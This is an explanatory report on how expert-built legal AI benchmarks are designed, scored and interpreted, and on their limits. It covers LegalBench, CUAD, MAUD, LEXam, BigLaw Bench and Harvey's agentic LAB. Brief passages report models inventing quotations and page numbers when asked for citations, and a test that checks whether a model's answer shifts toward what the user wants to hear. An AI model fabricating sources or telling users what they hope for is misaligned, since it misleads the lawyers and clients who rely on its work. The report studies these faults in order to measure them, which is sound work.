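# Expert-built benchmarks for legal AI: how they are made, how far to trust them, and how to use them in deployment decisions

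## What a legal AI benchmark is and who builds one

A legal AI benchmark is a fixed set of legal tasks, with a fixed way of scoring the answers, used to compare AI systems. Most of these systems are large language models (LLMs), which produce text in response to text, or products built on them. Guha, Nyarko and colleagues (2024), in *Building GenAI Benchmarks*, compare benchmarks to clinical trials and car crash tests, in which a developer tests a product under known conditions and observes what happens.

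Lawyers have good reason to want such tests. More than 1,700 legal cases have involved facts, precedents or laws made up by AI, according to Stanford HAI's *Legal AI's Legibility Problem* (2026), and the public still knows little about how often commercial tools make such mistakes.

### The parts of a test

Take an invented example. A company is about to sign a software contract with this clause: "Either party may end this agreement on 30 days' notice. On termination, the Customer shall pay all fees for the rest of the term." The instruction to the AI system is to act for the customer, explain the risk and suggest a fix. The clause and the instruction together make one task. A lawyer has written a rubric for it, which is a list of criteria for marking the answer, each of them pass or fail:

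1. The answer gives the notice period as 30 days.
2. The answer points out that the customer owes the remaining fees even if the supplier ends the contract.
3. The answer proposes a change that reduces what the customer would owe.

Suppose the system answers that the customer can leave on 30 days' notice but must pay for the rest of the term, and it recommends asking for a cap of three months' fees. This answer meets the first and third criteria but fails the second, which is probably the error the client would mind most.

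Benchmarks commonly turn this into a score in one of two ways. The criterion pass rate is the share of criteria that the work satisfies, here two out of three, or 67%. The all-pass rate is the share of tasks on which the work satisfies every criterion, so this task counts as zero. If the system then satisfies all three criteria on a second task, its criterion pass rate rises to 83% and its all-pass rate to 50%.

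When rubrics are long, a model's criterion pass rate can be much higher than its all-pass rate. Harvey, a company that sells AI software to law firms, released its Legal Agent Benchmark (LAB) in May 2026, with about 60 criteria per task on average. Vals AI, a company that specialises in testing AI, ranks models on LAB tasks in *HLAB-Vals-1.1*. In November 2026, the leading model had a criterion pass rate of 96.3% and an all-pass rate of 27.1%. If misses fell at random, a model with that criterion pass rate would meet every criterion on only about one in ten 60-criterion tasks. So, assuming the tasks in this ranking have rubrics of similar length, the misses are concentrated in some of the tasks.

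In the larger benchmarks, the grader is usually an LLM judge, a second language model that receives the work and the rubric and decides whether the work meets each criterion. Vals AI averages the results of two such judges. Artificial Analysis' *Harvey LAB-AA v1.1 Benchmark*, a rival ranking on LAB tasks, uses three.

The systems in these two rankings are agents, which are models that work in steps, opening files, running commands and revising drafts until they hand in a result. An agent needs a harness, the software around the model that determines its tools, instructions, limits and access to files. In Vals AI's harness, the agent has six tools for finding, reading and changing files and for running commands, and no internet access. Small differences between harnesses can affect results. Vals AI now prompts a model that stops without declaring its work finished, whereas previously the run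 ended. It warns that its current results are not comparable with its older ones or with those of Artificial Analysis.

Both rankings use a held-out set of 120 tasks, which the builder keeps private so that nobody can train a model on them. A model that has already seen the questions and answers may score well from memory.

### Why law is hard to test

A programmer can check software by running tests on it, but much of what lawyers produce is prose that somebody has to read, and readers may disagree about it. Whether a claim will succeed is clear when the claim is very strong or very weak, but Guha and colleagues point out that equally competent lawyers reasonably disagree about the cases in between. The result in court doesn't settle who did the better work either. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) note in *JudgmentBench* that strong briefs can fail on bad facts and weaker ones can win when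 the law clearly favours their side.

For a long time builders got around this with multiple-choice and classification questions, which are easy to mark but don't show most of the work, such as finding the right legal principle and applying it to the facts. Kapoor, Henderson and Narayanan (2024), in *Promises and pitfalls of artificial intelligence for legal applications*, argue that people are most likely to be overoptimistic about AI on the tasks that would change the profession most, because those tasks are harder to evaluate.

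The right answer also depends on place and date. *There is no free benchmark* (Guha, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) points out that a chest X-ray that shows pneumonia in Palo Alto also shows it in Tuscaloosa. But state and local law both govern evictions, so the same tenant's question can have different answers in two counties, and the answer can change by the next year. A thorough test of eviction advice might therefore need to cover every county, every year.

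Confidentiality also limits the material that builders can use. Real client files would be the best test material, but attorney-client privilege, which protects communications between lawyers and clients, stops firms from sharing them. University researchers therefore often can't see how lawyers use AI tools, and secrecy requirements may keep even vendors from observing how clients use the vendors' products. Builders use public documents and fictional clients instead.

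The last difficulty is money. For general tasks, researchers can hire online workers at $15 to $30 an hour, while Guha and colleagues put lawyers' rates at up to $1,000 an hour or more. The best-known costing concerns CUAD, a set of contracts with expert labels. *LegalBench-RAG* (2024) counts 9,283 pages, at least four reviews of each, five to ten minutes a review and $500 an hour. That comes to between $1.5 million and $3.1 million, and *LegalBench-RAG* settles on about $2 million. (The real project relied on volunteers.)

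Rubrics are expensive too. For *LexRubric* (2026), a benchmark of open-ended legal questions, three experts worked on each item in turn, at $44 to $74 per expert, so each item cost roughly $130 to $220. Grading adds to the cost. Yang and colleagues value the attorney time behind the judgments on their 30 tasks at about $48,500, though much of it was unpaid. Because of these costs, builders keep their benchmarks small, collect few opinions on each answer, and seldom repeat the human grading when new models come out.

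### From labelled contracts to agents

The first tests were labelled datasets. *LLMs4All* (2025), a review of language models across academic fields, lists four from before large language models: CUAD, CaseHOLD, EUR-Lex and COLIEE. In EUR-Lex, a program had to assign subject labels to European Union documents from a set of 3,956. CaseHOLD's builders avoided hiring annotators by automatically extracting the summaries that judges often write when they cite a case. They turned these into multiple-choice questions in which a program had to pick the summary that best supported a given passage. Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues built *CUAD* (2021) at greater expense, working with the Atticus Project, a non-profit organisation of legal experts. They gave each law student 70 to 100 hours of training in contract review before the labelling began. The finished dataset has 13,000 labels on some 500 contracts.

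Researchers designed most of these datasets for programs that learn one task from many labelled examples. Newer models could attempt a task from a written instruction with few or no examples, and researchers began giving them law exams, including the bar exam, which models passed. But in *Evaluation of Large Language Models in Legal Applications*, Hu, Liu and colleagues (2026) say that exam questions and the equally popular task of predicting court judgments are not enough to assess performance in real legal work, where sound reasoning and fair treatment matter as well as the final answer.

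*LegalBench* (Guha, Nyarko and colleagues, 2023) came next, in August 2023, with 162 tasks, many of them written by legal professionals. The best models now score about 88% on it, according to Vals AI's *LegalBench Leaderboard and Methodology*. Newer models had made such a collection practical because they needed only a handful of examples per task, so the effort that once went into one large training set could go into many small tests.

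LegalBench still relied largely on predefined answers. Harvey moved to open-ended work with BigLaw Bench, which it announced on August 29, 2024. ("BigLaw" is the American nickname for the largest commercial firms.) According to Harvey's *Introducing BigLaw Bench* (2024), the company started from time entries, the records of client work that lawyers keep for billing. Its in-house lawyers turned these entries into prompts, most with documents attached. One task was to build a chronology from five trial exhibits and find the contradictions between them. Another was to draft board resolutions approving the hire of a lawyer who is related to a company officer. Harvey kept most of the 100 tasks private.

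Each task had its own rubric, and the scoring differed from the pass/fail criteria above. A criterion earned points according to its importance, and faults such as invented facts, irrelevant material or the wrong tone cost points. The answer score was the net total divided by the positive points available:

answer score = (points earned − points deducted) ÷ positive points available

If a task offers 20 points and a draft earns 16 but loses 3 for an invented fact, the draft scores 13/20, or 65%. A separate source score measured how many of the correct statements had an accurate reference. For example, if the rubric required the draft to state a termination fee of $10 million, the draft earned the sourcing point by linking that figure to the place in the documents that proves it.

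Artificial Lawyer's *Harvey Launches Legal GenAI Evaluation System* reported the first results. Harvey's own system had an answer score of 74%, against 61% for OpenAI's GPT-4o. The source scores were 68% for Harvey, 24% for GPT-4o and 8% for Anthropic's Claude 3.5. All of these systems are long obsolete, and even at the time the source scores needed careful interpretation. Harvey found that few of the general models cited documents unless told to, and that when its team asked for citations, the models made up quotations and page numbers.

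Harvey described the 74% answer score as the percentage of a lawyer-quality work product that the model completes, and Artificial Lawyer read it the same way. On this reading, the machine does three quarters of the work and the lawyer does the rest. This doesn't follow, because a memo can collect 74% of the points and lack the one finding that decides the deal. Harvey later adopted a similar view. In *Open-Sourcing Harvey's Long Horizon Legal Agent Benchmark*, which announced LAB, Grupen, Pereyra and Pereyra (2026) write that a report which identifies eight of ten risks "is not 80% useful", and LAB counts a task as complete only if every criterion passes.

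Before February 2025, most published scores for legal products came from the companies selling them. That month, Vals AI published a study of four vendors' tools on seven kinds of legal task, with a control group of lawyers who did not know they were part of it. LawNext's *Legal AI Tools Show Promise in First of Its Kind Benchmark Study* (2025) called the study the first systematic attempt of its kind by an independent tester.

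LAB introduced agents to legal testing on May 6, 2026. Grupen and colleagues argue that earlier benchmarks, including their own BigLaw Bench, graded short exercises such as reading a contract and answering a question. In LAB, an agent gets a brief instruction and a folder of documents from a fictional client's file, and must produce the finished memo or contract.

Not everyone favours longer rubrics. In *LegalBench2*, Guha (2026) objects to treating legal work as right or wrong, and instead uses rankings based on practising lawyers' choices between pairs of answers. Yang and colleagues see no settled standard for evaluating legal AI.

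### Who builds them, and what they want to know

Vendors of legal software, such as Harvey and Thomson Reuters, want to know whether a new version of their product is better than the last one and whether it beats the general models that anyone can buy. They also want to show customers the results, which gives them a stake in the outcome. Harvey also wants to use LAB to improve agents by training them on the rubric scores.

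AI laboratories build broader benchmarks. OpenAI's GDPval covers 44 occupations across many fields, including law. A laboratory can use such a test to learn which kinds of paid work its models handle and where they need more training. Much of the training material comes from data suppliers such as Scale AI, Mercor and Surge AI, which recruit professionals to write tasks and mark answers. Scale AI also built *PRBench* (2025), which has over 1,100 expert-written tasks in finance and law and more than 19,000 criteria for marking answers. A benchmark that exposes a weakness in current models presumably also helps a supplier decide what training data to sell next.

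University groups are more interested in what kinds of legal reasoning a model can do, and in whether the testing methods work. Guha and colleagues point out that academics often can't get access to commercial legal products, and that journals and conferences reward a new benchmark much more than more results on an old one.

Independent testers such as Vals AI and Artificial Analysis fill part of that gap by running many models under the same conditions and publishing cost and speed alongside quality. In Vals AI's LAB ranking, the cost per task ranges from 6 cents to about $25. Testers don't always write the questions themselves. Vals AI creates many of its benchmarks in-house, but both companies' LAB rankings use Harvey's tasks and rubrics.

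Law firms have the most practical use for a benchmark, which is deciding which tool to buy and for which work. LawNext's *Some Thoughts on Harvey's Launch of LAB* suggests that a firm could ask competing vendors for their results in the practice areas it cares about. Firms also know best what real legal work looks like, and eight of them, including Reed Smith and Ogletree Deakins, helped build the set of more than 500 samples for the 2025 Vals study. Firms that test tools on their own have little reason to publish the results, because knowing which tool works best gives them an advantage over competitors.

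People who can't afford a lawyer are the least likely to have a benchmark built for them, although there are exceptions. In November 2026, EconoTimes' *AI Legal Benchmark Finds Local Referrals Lag Behind Legal Explanations* reported that Vals AI and NextLadder Ventures had tested how well 23 models serve as a first guide for people with civil legal problems. The models met only 30% to 50% of the criteria for directing users to local services. Public bodies could take on more of this work. Guha and colleagues point to the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, which has tested face recognition systems on private data since 1994, but they doubt that state regulators of the legal profession have the expertise or the money to do the same for law.

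## Deciding whether a public test is enough

Before paying lawyers to write new tasks, a firm or laboratory should check whether a public test already measures what it needs to know. The main candidates are LegalBench, which covers many small legal skills; CUAD and MAUD, which cover contracts; and LEXam, which consists of law school exam questions.

### What the public tests ask

American lawyers often analyse a problem by identifying the legal issue, recalling the rule, applying it to the facts and reaching a conclusion. Guha and colleagues organised LegalBench around these four steps and added two other skills, interpreting legal texts and understanding legal arguments. Of the 162 tasks, 119 test interpretation and only five test rule recall. In 112 tasks the model chooses between two answers, and another 35 tasks are multiple choice.

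In one task, the model has to decide which body of law governs a contract. The prompt explains that the Uniform Commercial Code (UCC), a set of American rules on commerce, covers sales of moveable goods, while the common law covers real estate and services. It then describes a contract "for Alice to sell her bike to Bob for $50". The correct answer is "UCC".

A program can grade that answer. To test the application step, the researchers also had the model explain its answer, and a person with legal training graded the explanation. If the model chose the UCC "because the UCC governs all goods", the explanation was correct but contained no analysis, since it never mentioned that a bike is a good. In 2023, GPT-4 averaged 89.9% on reaching the right outcome and 79.7% on analysis.

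LegalBench has other limits. Its texts are short because most models at the time could process only a few pages. Every question is supposed to have one right answer, and most of the law is American. Each task also tests a single step, whereas a lawyer has to work through every step with the same facts.

CUAD tests whether a model can find specific passages in long documents. It has 510 commercial contracts that companies filed with the US Securities and Exchange Commission, and it covers 41 types of clause, such as renewal terms and limits on assigning the contract to someone else. For each type, the model has to highlight the relevant passages or return nothing if there are none. On average, about 0.25% of a contract is relevant to a given type. When the best model in *CUAD* was set to find 80% of the relevant passages, only 44% of its highlights were relevant.

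LegalBench reuses CUAD's labels in an easier form. The model sees a single clause and answers a yes-or-no question about it, such as whether it gives one party the right to audit the other's books. GPT-4 already averaged at least 88% on these tasks in 2023. A firm can't tell from a high score whether the model would have found the clause in a long contract.

*MAUD* (Wang, Scardigli and colleagues, 2023) tests the next step, working out what a clause means. It uses 152 merger agreements and 92 multiple-choice questions from an American Bar Association study of deal terms. For each question, the model gets the relevant clause and picks an answer. Volunteers spent over 10,000 hours on the labels, which the researchers value at more than $5 million. Some answers were so rare that legal experts edited real clauses to create more examples. The deals were all purchases of US public companies for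 more than $200 million and closed in 2021, so the results may not carry over to smaller or private deals. These questions were much harder for early models, and GPT-4 averaged 47.8% on the LegalBench versions.

*LEXam* (Fan, Ni and colleagues, 2025), the newest of the four tests, draws on 340 exams in Swiss, European and international law that the University of Zurich set between 2016 and 2023. The exams contain 2,841 open questions, each with a reference answer, and the researchers made 4,696 multiple-choice questions from the rest. Three LLM judges mark each open answer, and the lowest score counts. GPT-5 did best, with 70.2 out of 100.

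The same knowledge of law can produce a high or low score on the multiple-choice questions, depending on how many options they offer. A typical question gives several legal statements and asks which are correct, and each option is a combination of statements. With five statements there are 32 possible combinations. If the question offers only four of them, a model can often eliminate the wrong ones after judging two or three statements. If it offers all 32, the model has to judge every statement correctly. On the same questions, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 68.6% with four options and 35.6% with 32. If its errors were independent, 35.6% would correspond to judging about 81% of the individual statements correctly (0.81 to the fifth power is about 0.35).

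With 16 options, the best published scores are 52.5% for GPT-5.2 and 52.4% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Today's best models are well ahead of both and would presumably score higher.

### Why LegalBench no longer separates the leading models

In Vals AI's LegalBench ranking of October 1, 2026, Claude Fable 5 came first with 88.56%, followed by Claude Fable 5.1 with 88.51% and Gemini 4 Argon with 88.30%. The gap between first and third is about one question in 400. Gemini 3 Pro, which was nearly a year old by then, scored 87.03%. Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite, in 38th place, scored 84.07%, and its output costs a twentieth as much as the leader's.

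Researchers call a test like this saturated. Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, define saturation as the point where the top models are statistically indistinguishable and close to the highest score that seems achievable. They measure it by comparing the gap between the first and fifth models with the uncertainty in that gap:

R = (s₁ − s₅) ÷ SE

SE = √[(s₁(1 − s₁) + s₅(1 − s₅)) ÷ √n]

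saturation index = exp(−R²)

Here s₁ and s₅ are the two scores and n is the number of questions. An index of 0.7 or more counts as high saturation, and 29 of the 60 benchmarks in the study reached it.

The fifth model on the Vals ranking scores 87.26%. Harvey's *Tenet Research Preview* reports that Vals AI uses 200 questions per task, which would be about 32,000 questions in total if every task has that many. The index would then be about 0.87, and it would be higher with fewer questions.

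This result depends heavily on one choice in the formula. Akhtar and colleagues divide by the square root of n instead of n, so that very large tests don't dominate their results. This treats 32,000 questions as if they were about 180. If all 32,000 count, chance explains gaps of up to about half a point, and the fifth model is clearly worse than the first. The top three are still too close to separate. Comparing the models question by question could reveal a smaller difference, but it would hardly matter to a buyer. For comparison, Guha and colleagues found in 2023 that changing the examples in the prompt moved scores by up to 20 points on some tasks.

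Model scores are more spread out on LEXam than on LegalBench, and the ranking is sometimes different. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 67.4 on LEXam's open questions and the newer Gemini 3 Pro scored 55.4, but Gemini 3 Pro leads by almost three points on LegalBench. It's unclear how much of this reversal comes from the models' legal ability and how much from their settings or the judges that graded the answers.

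A firm's own test may not last much longer than a public one. Akhtar and colleagues found no meaningful difference in saturation between public and private tests, or between multiple-choice and open-ended ones. The public-private comparison is weak because the study included only four private tests. The study did find that tests with more questions were less saturated and, more tentatively, that the same was true of tests put together by experts.

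### How much of the gap is a bad answer key?

The leading model scores more than 11 points short of a perfect score on LegalBench. Some of the lost points surely reflect real mistakes, but others may come from questions where the model is right and the answer key is wrong. There seems to be no published error rate for LegalBench's answer key, so evidence of its accuracy has to come from related tests.

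CUAD supplied many of LegalBench's tasks. *LexGLUE* (2021), an earlier collection of legal tests, left CUAD out, partly because its labels were inconsistent. When labelling the parties to a contract, some labels contained just a company's name and others a whole phrase. This matters less in LegalBench, where the model only has to recognise the type of clause. *When Local Definitions Are Missing* (2026) reviewed nine questions about CUAD contracts and found that the contract clearly supported the answer key in only two. One key treated user guides and technical manuals as outside the rights granted, although the contract expressly granted rights to "Documentation". But these nine were a small selection of newly derived questions, so they are weak evidence about CUAD's own labels.

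*From Query to Counsel* (2026) reports that LawBench, a widely used Chinese test, has a substantial number of flawed answers in its consultation questions, including wrong legal conclusions and misread statutes. The researchers had lawyers correct the answers line by line.

Even a modest error rate would change how the top scores look. Suppose that 5% of the answers in a set of yes/no questions were wrong. A perfect lawyer would score 95%. A model that scored 88.56% would really be right on about 93% of the questions, if its mistakes had nothing to do with those in the key:

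true accuracy = (score − error rate) ÷ (1 − 2 × error rate) = (0.8856 − 0.05) ÷ 0.90 ≈ 0.93

Finding the real error rate could take fairly little work. *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (2026) describes a method for cybersecurity tests. The researchers flagged each question on which at least half of the models chose the same answer and the key had a different one. A language model then checked the flagged questions against authoritative sources, and people validated the results. Of about 1,000 questions checked, the key was wrong in 24% and right in 65%, with most of the rest uncertain, so the models' shared answer was usually wrong when it differed from the key.

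Lawyers could check LegalBench in the same way. If the models agreed with each other but not with the answer key on 8% of the questions, and the key was wrong on a quarter of those, errors in the key would account for two of the missing 11 points. The check would miss some errors, such as those on questions where the models split between several answers or have memorised a wrong answer from the key. Until someone runs the check, it seems reasonable to guess that errors in the key explain a few of the 11 points, and to ignore differences of a point or less between the top models.

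### Problems with the marking

Some models also lose points for correct answers. In one LegalBench task, the model has to classify trademarks by how distinctive they are, and the correct answer for one of them is "fanciful", the term for an invented word. If a chat model replies "the mark is fanciful", a program that requires an exact match will mark it wrong. LegalBench dates from a time when many models simply continued the prompt, so they were more likely to give only the word. Harvey avoided this problem by making its model answer in a fixed format, and it left out one task that has to be marked by hand. Two testers can therefore report different LegalBench scores for the same model even if neither made a mistake.

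CUAD needs a looser rule because a model may highlight slightly more or less text than the lawyer did. The program divides the number of distinct words the two passages share by the number of distinct words in the two combined, and counts a score of 0.5 or more as a match. Suppose a lawyer marked a sentence of 20 distinct words, and the model highlights the whole paragraph, which has 50. The score is 20/50, or 0.4, so the program records both a missed clause and a false alarm, although a lawyer reading the highlighted paragraph would find the right sentence immediately.

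The original metric of CUAD and MAUD, AUPR, is harder to use because it requires the model's probability for each answer, which most of the leading closed models don't provide. With these probabilities, a tester can set a threshold for accepting answers. At a low threshold, the model finds more of the right passages (higher recall), but a smaller share of what it returns is right (lower precision). AUPR is the area under the curve that shows precision at every level of recall as the threshold changes.

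Harvey therefore used substitute metrics. For CUAD it calculated F1, a single number that combines precision and recall for the passages the model returns. For MAUD it counted how often the model picked the right answer. Both metrics are sensible, but their scores can't be compared with the old results, such as the best AUPR of 57.8% in *MAUD*.

Even precision can be calculated in different ways. Tekin (2026), in *Abstention Errors and Segment Support in CUAD*, tested an older model that often returned several overlapping versions of the same passage. CUAD's formula counts a correct passage once, however many versions the model returns, but it counts every wrong string. By that formula, the model's precision was 8.2%, although 20.3% of the strings it returned matched a correct passage. The second figure is more useful to a firm estimating how much useless text its lawyers would have to read.

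### What public tests still do well

The most obvious advantage of a public test is its low cost. The tasks are free, a program can mark most of the answers, and a sample is often enough. Harvey used at most 20 examples for each MAUD question, 1,840 in all, and the standard errors were below one percentage point. Anyone can also repeat the test. LegalBench comes with standard prompts and documentation for each task, so an outsider can check a vendor's claim or test a new model on the day it comes out.

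Public tests also cover many narrow skills that a firm would struggle to test on its own. *Task organization*, the LegalBench page from the Stanford research group Hazy Research, lists separate tasks on whether a confidentiality agreement lets the recipient share information with employees and whether the recipient must return it when the agreement ends. A firm that needs one of these skills should look at the score for that task and ignore the average.

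An organization should also check how many examples the score is based on. In CUAD's standard test set of 102 contracts, Tekin found that only nine of the 41 clause types have at least 30 contracts with the clause and 30 without it. For governing law, the older model made no false alarms on the 19 contracts that lack such a clause. With so few contracts, its actual rate of false alarms could still be as high as about 17%.

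Finally, a saturated test can still detect when training a model to do one thing better has made it worse at others. When Harvey trained its Tenet model for long legal tasks, it ran LegalBench, CUAD and MAUD to check that the model had kept its general legal knowledge, and found that it had. A rise from 88.3% to 88.6% on LegalBench means very little, but a fall to 80% would be a clear warning.

### What a high score means

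A correct choice doesn't prove that the model knew the law behind it. *Knowing the Form, Not the Function* (2026) examined the legal provisions that four models cited when answering benchmark questions, and found that they often chose the right answer while citing the wrong provision, and often did the reverse. A right answer with the wrong provision is of little use to a lawyer who has to cite authority to a court.

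Sometimes the question even contains the answer. Many builders take labels from the information that courts publish with their decisions, and the label can also appear in the text the model reads. *Multi-Legal-Bench* (2026) recommends three checks: the score from always guessing the most common answer, the score from a simple keyword search, and the scores of several models after the label words have been removed from the text. If a keyword search does nearly as well as the model, the test mostly measures whether the model can find a word.

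The table compares public tests with tests of finished legal work such as BigLaw Bench and LAB. Lawyers helped make both kinds, so the main difference is what the model has to produce.

| | Public tests (LegalBench, CUAD, MAUD, LEXam) | Expert-built tests of legal work (BigLaw Bench, LAB) |
|---|---|---|
| Source of tasks | Older datasets, public contracts, past exams and questions by legal professionals | Tasks that lawyers model on client work |
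| Answer form | Mostly a label, a choice or a highlighted passage; LEXam also has essays | Memos, contracts and other documents |
| Marking | Mostly a program with an answer key; LLM judges for LEXam's essays | A separate rubric for each task, in LAB with LLM judges |
| Cost | Free tasks and usually cheap runs | Expensive to write; from 6 cents to about $25 per task to run LAB |
| Secrecy | Public questions and answers, which models may have memorised | Most of BigLaw Bench and 120 LAB tasks are private |
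| What a high score lets one say | The model answers short, well-defined questions of this kind correctly | The model's documents meet most of the criteria that lawyers set for such tasks |

### When a public test is enough

A public test is enough when it covers the same kind of question, under the same law and on similar documents, as the planned work, and when the difference between the candidates is too large to come from chance or from errors in the labels or marking.

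Suppose a company has already extracted the key clauses from thousands of American commercial contracts and wants to know which ones let the other side audit its books. LegalBench has a task for this. If one model scores 95% on it and another 80%, the company can choose the first without writing its own test. If the system must first find the clauses in the full contracts, the company should use the original CUAD task and check how many examples that task has. If the system must also advise on whether to accept the clause, neither test is enough, because neither covers advice. The company can still use them to drop the weak models, then have lawyers write tasks to test the remaining ones.

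## Choosing and writing the tasks

When no public test fits, a firm or laboratory has to build its own. It decides which work to cover, samples tasks from that work, writes an instruction for each task, assembles the documents, specifies what the system must hand in, and asks a second expert to check the task.

### Which work to cover

Builders usually begin by dividing legal work into categories. Harvey split the tasks in BigLaw Bench into transactional work and litigation, and then by type of work. Advising on corporate strategy makes up 28.3% of the transactional tasks, and drafting 24.5%. In litigation, the largest categories are analysing court filings (25.5%) and case management (23.4%). *PLAWBENCH* (Shi, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a test of Chinese legal practice, took its categories from top law firms' lists of practice areas, international rankings of firms and websites that give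 legal advice to the public.

A list of lawyers' tasks made for another purpose can help benchmark builders find gaps in their coverage. O\*NET, the US government's database of occupations, has such a list, and *Agent-R$^2$* (2026), a project that generates office tasks for AI agents, reproduces it. The list includes drafting contracts, analysing the probable outcomes of cases, interviewing clients and witnesses, supervising legal assistants and acting as an executor. Legal benchmarks mostly cover the first two.

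A benchmark's mix of categories can greatly change a model's score. Vals AI's *Legal Research Bench* (2026) tests agents on questions from eight areas of US law. On average, the models fully answered 48.8% of health law questions and 15.9% of family law questions.

A builder should therefore weight each category by its share of the real work. Suppose a system completes 80% of contract reviews and 40% of dispute memos, and contract reviews are 90% of a firm's work:

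expected completion rate = 0.9 × 80% + 0.1 × 40% = 76%

A test with equal numbers of each would give 60%. The firm can still include extra dispute memos, perhaps because mistakes in them have serious consequences, as long as it corrects for them when it calculates the average. It also needs enough tasks in each category. Legal Research Bench scores only 11 immigration questions, so one question moves the immigration result by nine points.

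PLawBench gives its drafting tasks unusually heavy weight. It contains 750 case analyses, 60 consultations and 40 drafting tasks, which count for 50%, 20% and 30% of the overall score respectively. One drafting task therefore counts about 11 times as much as one case analysis. That may be sensible if drafting matters more in practice, but almost a third of the result then depends on only 40 tasks.

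### Where the tasks come from

Harvey based BigLaw Bench on lawyers' time entries. It argued that lawyers bill for all their work, so a broad set of entries should closely reflect legal practice. Each entry records a job that somebody did for a client, which is a big advantage over a task that a researcher thinks up. But an entry includes few of the facts, so the task writer still has to find or write suitable documents. Harvey also favoured tasks that the models of 2024 could do or should have been able to do. The benchmark therefore sampled the work that looked suitable for AI, and Harvey said that it fell far short of covering everything lawyers do.

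For LAB, Grupen and colleagues took matters that practising lawyers had handled and broke each one into the tasks that an associate, a junior lawyer at a firm, would normally get. Each task therefore stays connected to the circumstances that gave rise to it. A single company purchase, for example, can produce a contract review, a set of board resolutions and a list of disclosures to the buyer.

The disadvantage is that many of the tasks are similar. At least three LAB tasks involve checking a target company's contracts for clauses that a takeover would trigger. One of them, *Change of Control Provision Extraction and Risk Analysis for Reverse Triangular Merger*, has eight files, and another, *Material Contract Review*, has 17. A model that is good at this job gets credit for it several times, so LAB's 1,250 tasks provide less independent evidence than 1,250 unrelated tasks would.

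Vals AI asked eight law firms to choose the types of task they wanted tested in its 2025 study, described in its *Industry Reports*. The firms then supplied questions, documents, ideal answers and marking points, and noted how senior a lawyer would normally do each job. This gives a good picture of what firms want from AI, but it restricts the material to what they are willing to share. According to LegalTechTalk, a legal technology conference, the plan was for firms to provide documents that were public or not confidential. Questions from large firms can also be quite simple. For example, most of the 30 data extraction questions were about a single piece of information in a single document.

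Thomson Reuters had lawyers write tasks from their own experience for CoCoBench, the benchmark it uses to test CoCounsel, its AI product for lawyers. According to Alexander (2026), in *Why Legal AI Needs a New Standard*, each task has a query in the words a practitioner would use, representative contracts, pleadings or letters, and a model answer that attorneys drafted and reviewed. More than 100 legal experts contributed, and lawyers and engineers spent over 15,000 hours on the project. Alexander reported "hundreds" of tasks in May 2026, and Hron (2026), in *The Next Phase of Professional AI Is Here*, reported more than 1,000 in June. That is roughly 15 hours per task, or considerably more if the hours went into the smaller set.

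PLawBench relies on court judgments, records of consultations with individuals, and complex cases from leading Chinese firms. Judgments are public and plentiful, but they cover only disputes that reached a court, and much of a lawyer's work is meant to keep disputes from getting there.

All of these methods are more systematic than LegalBench's. Its contributors submitted tasks they found "interesting" or "useful", according to Hazy Research's *A collaboratively built large language model benchmark for legal reasoning*. A firm building a private test would probably do best to combine methods. It can use its time records to decide how many tasks of each kind to write, and draw realistic situations from its closed matters, with new names and documents to protect clients.

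### How LAB sets up a task

A LAB task imitates the way a partner gives work to an associate. The instruction averages about 50 words and states what the partner needs, with little about how to do it. The client matter, the closed set of documents that comes with it, mixes important files with peripheral ones and spreads the legal issues across several of them. (Harvey used software to help generate the documents.)

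The tasks in LAB cover 24 practice areas, from mergers and tax to immigration and insurance. Harbor, a framework for running agent benchmarks, displays the names of 100 tasks. Of these, 40 begin with "draft", 16 with "identify" and 13 with "extract", but only one with "research". Some are far from corporate law, such as a motion to reopen deportation proceedings and a divorce settlement. Harvey says that large firms have hundreds of distinct practices, and that many kinds of task are missing even within the 24 areas. LawNext notes that a company selling legal AI decided, together with its research partners, what counts as good legal work in LAB.

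### The Crestview acquisition

Grupen and colleagues illustrate LAB with the fictional $458 million purchase of Crestview Software Solutions. A company's contracts often stay in force when it is sold, but a change-of-control clause can let the other party terminate the contract, demand early repayment of a loan, or require its consent before the sale. The buyer needs to find these clauses before closing, because losing a major contract could make Crestview worth much less than the price.

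The partner wants the agent to review the data room (the documents a seller opens to a buyer), find the change-of-control provisions and assess the risk they pose to the deal. The agent must also recommend next steps and draft a memo for the deal team and the board.

LAB's public files contain a task called *Analyze Change of Control Provisions Across Target's Material Contracts* that appears to be this one. It has 19 files: 15 agreements, two memos about the deal, an excerpt from an annual report and a deferred compensation plan. Harvey describes eight of the contracts as material, so about half of the agreements may matter little. The file names don't show which eight are material. Two of the agreements are credit agreements with different lenders, and four company names appear on two agreements each.

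A careful agent would read the two memos first, because the structure of a deal affects which clauses it triggers. It would then read the definitions in every agreement, along with any clause that has "change of control" in its heading. The agreements define the term differently, so the same purchase could trigger one clause but not another. An agent that searched only for termination rights would miss other consequences, such as the Pinnacle licence ceasing to be exclusive after a change of control.

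Finally, the agent has to write up its findings in a memo. The memo needs an executive summary that maps the risks, an analysis of each relevant contract, a severity rating for each problem and a recommendation for reducing each risk. An LLM judge then marks the memo against 57 criteria.

### How much the instruction should give away

The instruction in the public files is even shorter than Harvey's description of the partner's request. In 24 words, it tells the agent to review the contracts and an internal memo for change-of-control and assignment provisions and to prepare "a comprehensive deal team report". It then gives a file name for the report. It doesn't mention next steps, severity ratings or the board.

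A short instruction tests whether the agent recommends next steps without being told to, as a good associate would. But the less an instruction contains, the more the score depends on whether the agent guesses what the task's author wanted. An agent might describe every risk correctly in prose and lose points because it didn't label them "high" or "medium".

Other LAB instructions are much more explicit. In *Escalate Merger Agreement Out Of Policy Terms*, the agent is told to name the policy limit that each term exceeds, say by how much, and assess the financial, legal and strategic risk. This instruction tests less judgment, but a failure is easier to interpret because the agent can't have misunderstood what the author wanted. To test both whether a system can do the analysis at all and whether it can work from a vague request, a builder could write an explicit and a vague version of the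 same task.

A question's wording can also push a model towards an answer. Harvey's *Expanding BigLaw Bench* (2026) describes an experiment with a most-favoured-nation clause, which entitles an investor to better terms that other investors receive. Harvey asked how likely certain actions were to trigger the clause, a question whose answer experts agreed on. It asked neutrally, then as a fund manager hoping for a loophole, and then as an investor hoping for the benefit. Any change in the prediction meant that the model's answer depended on what the user wanted to hear. Lawyers often ask questions with a preferred answer in mind, so a test with only neutral questions could miss this fault.

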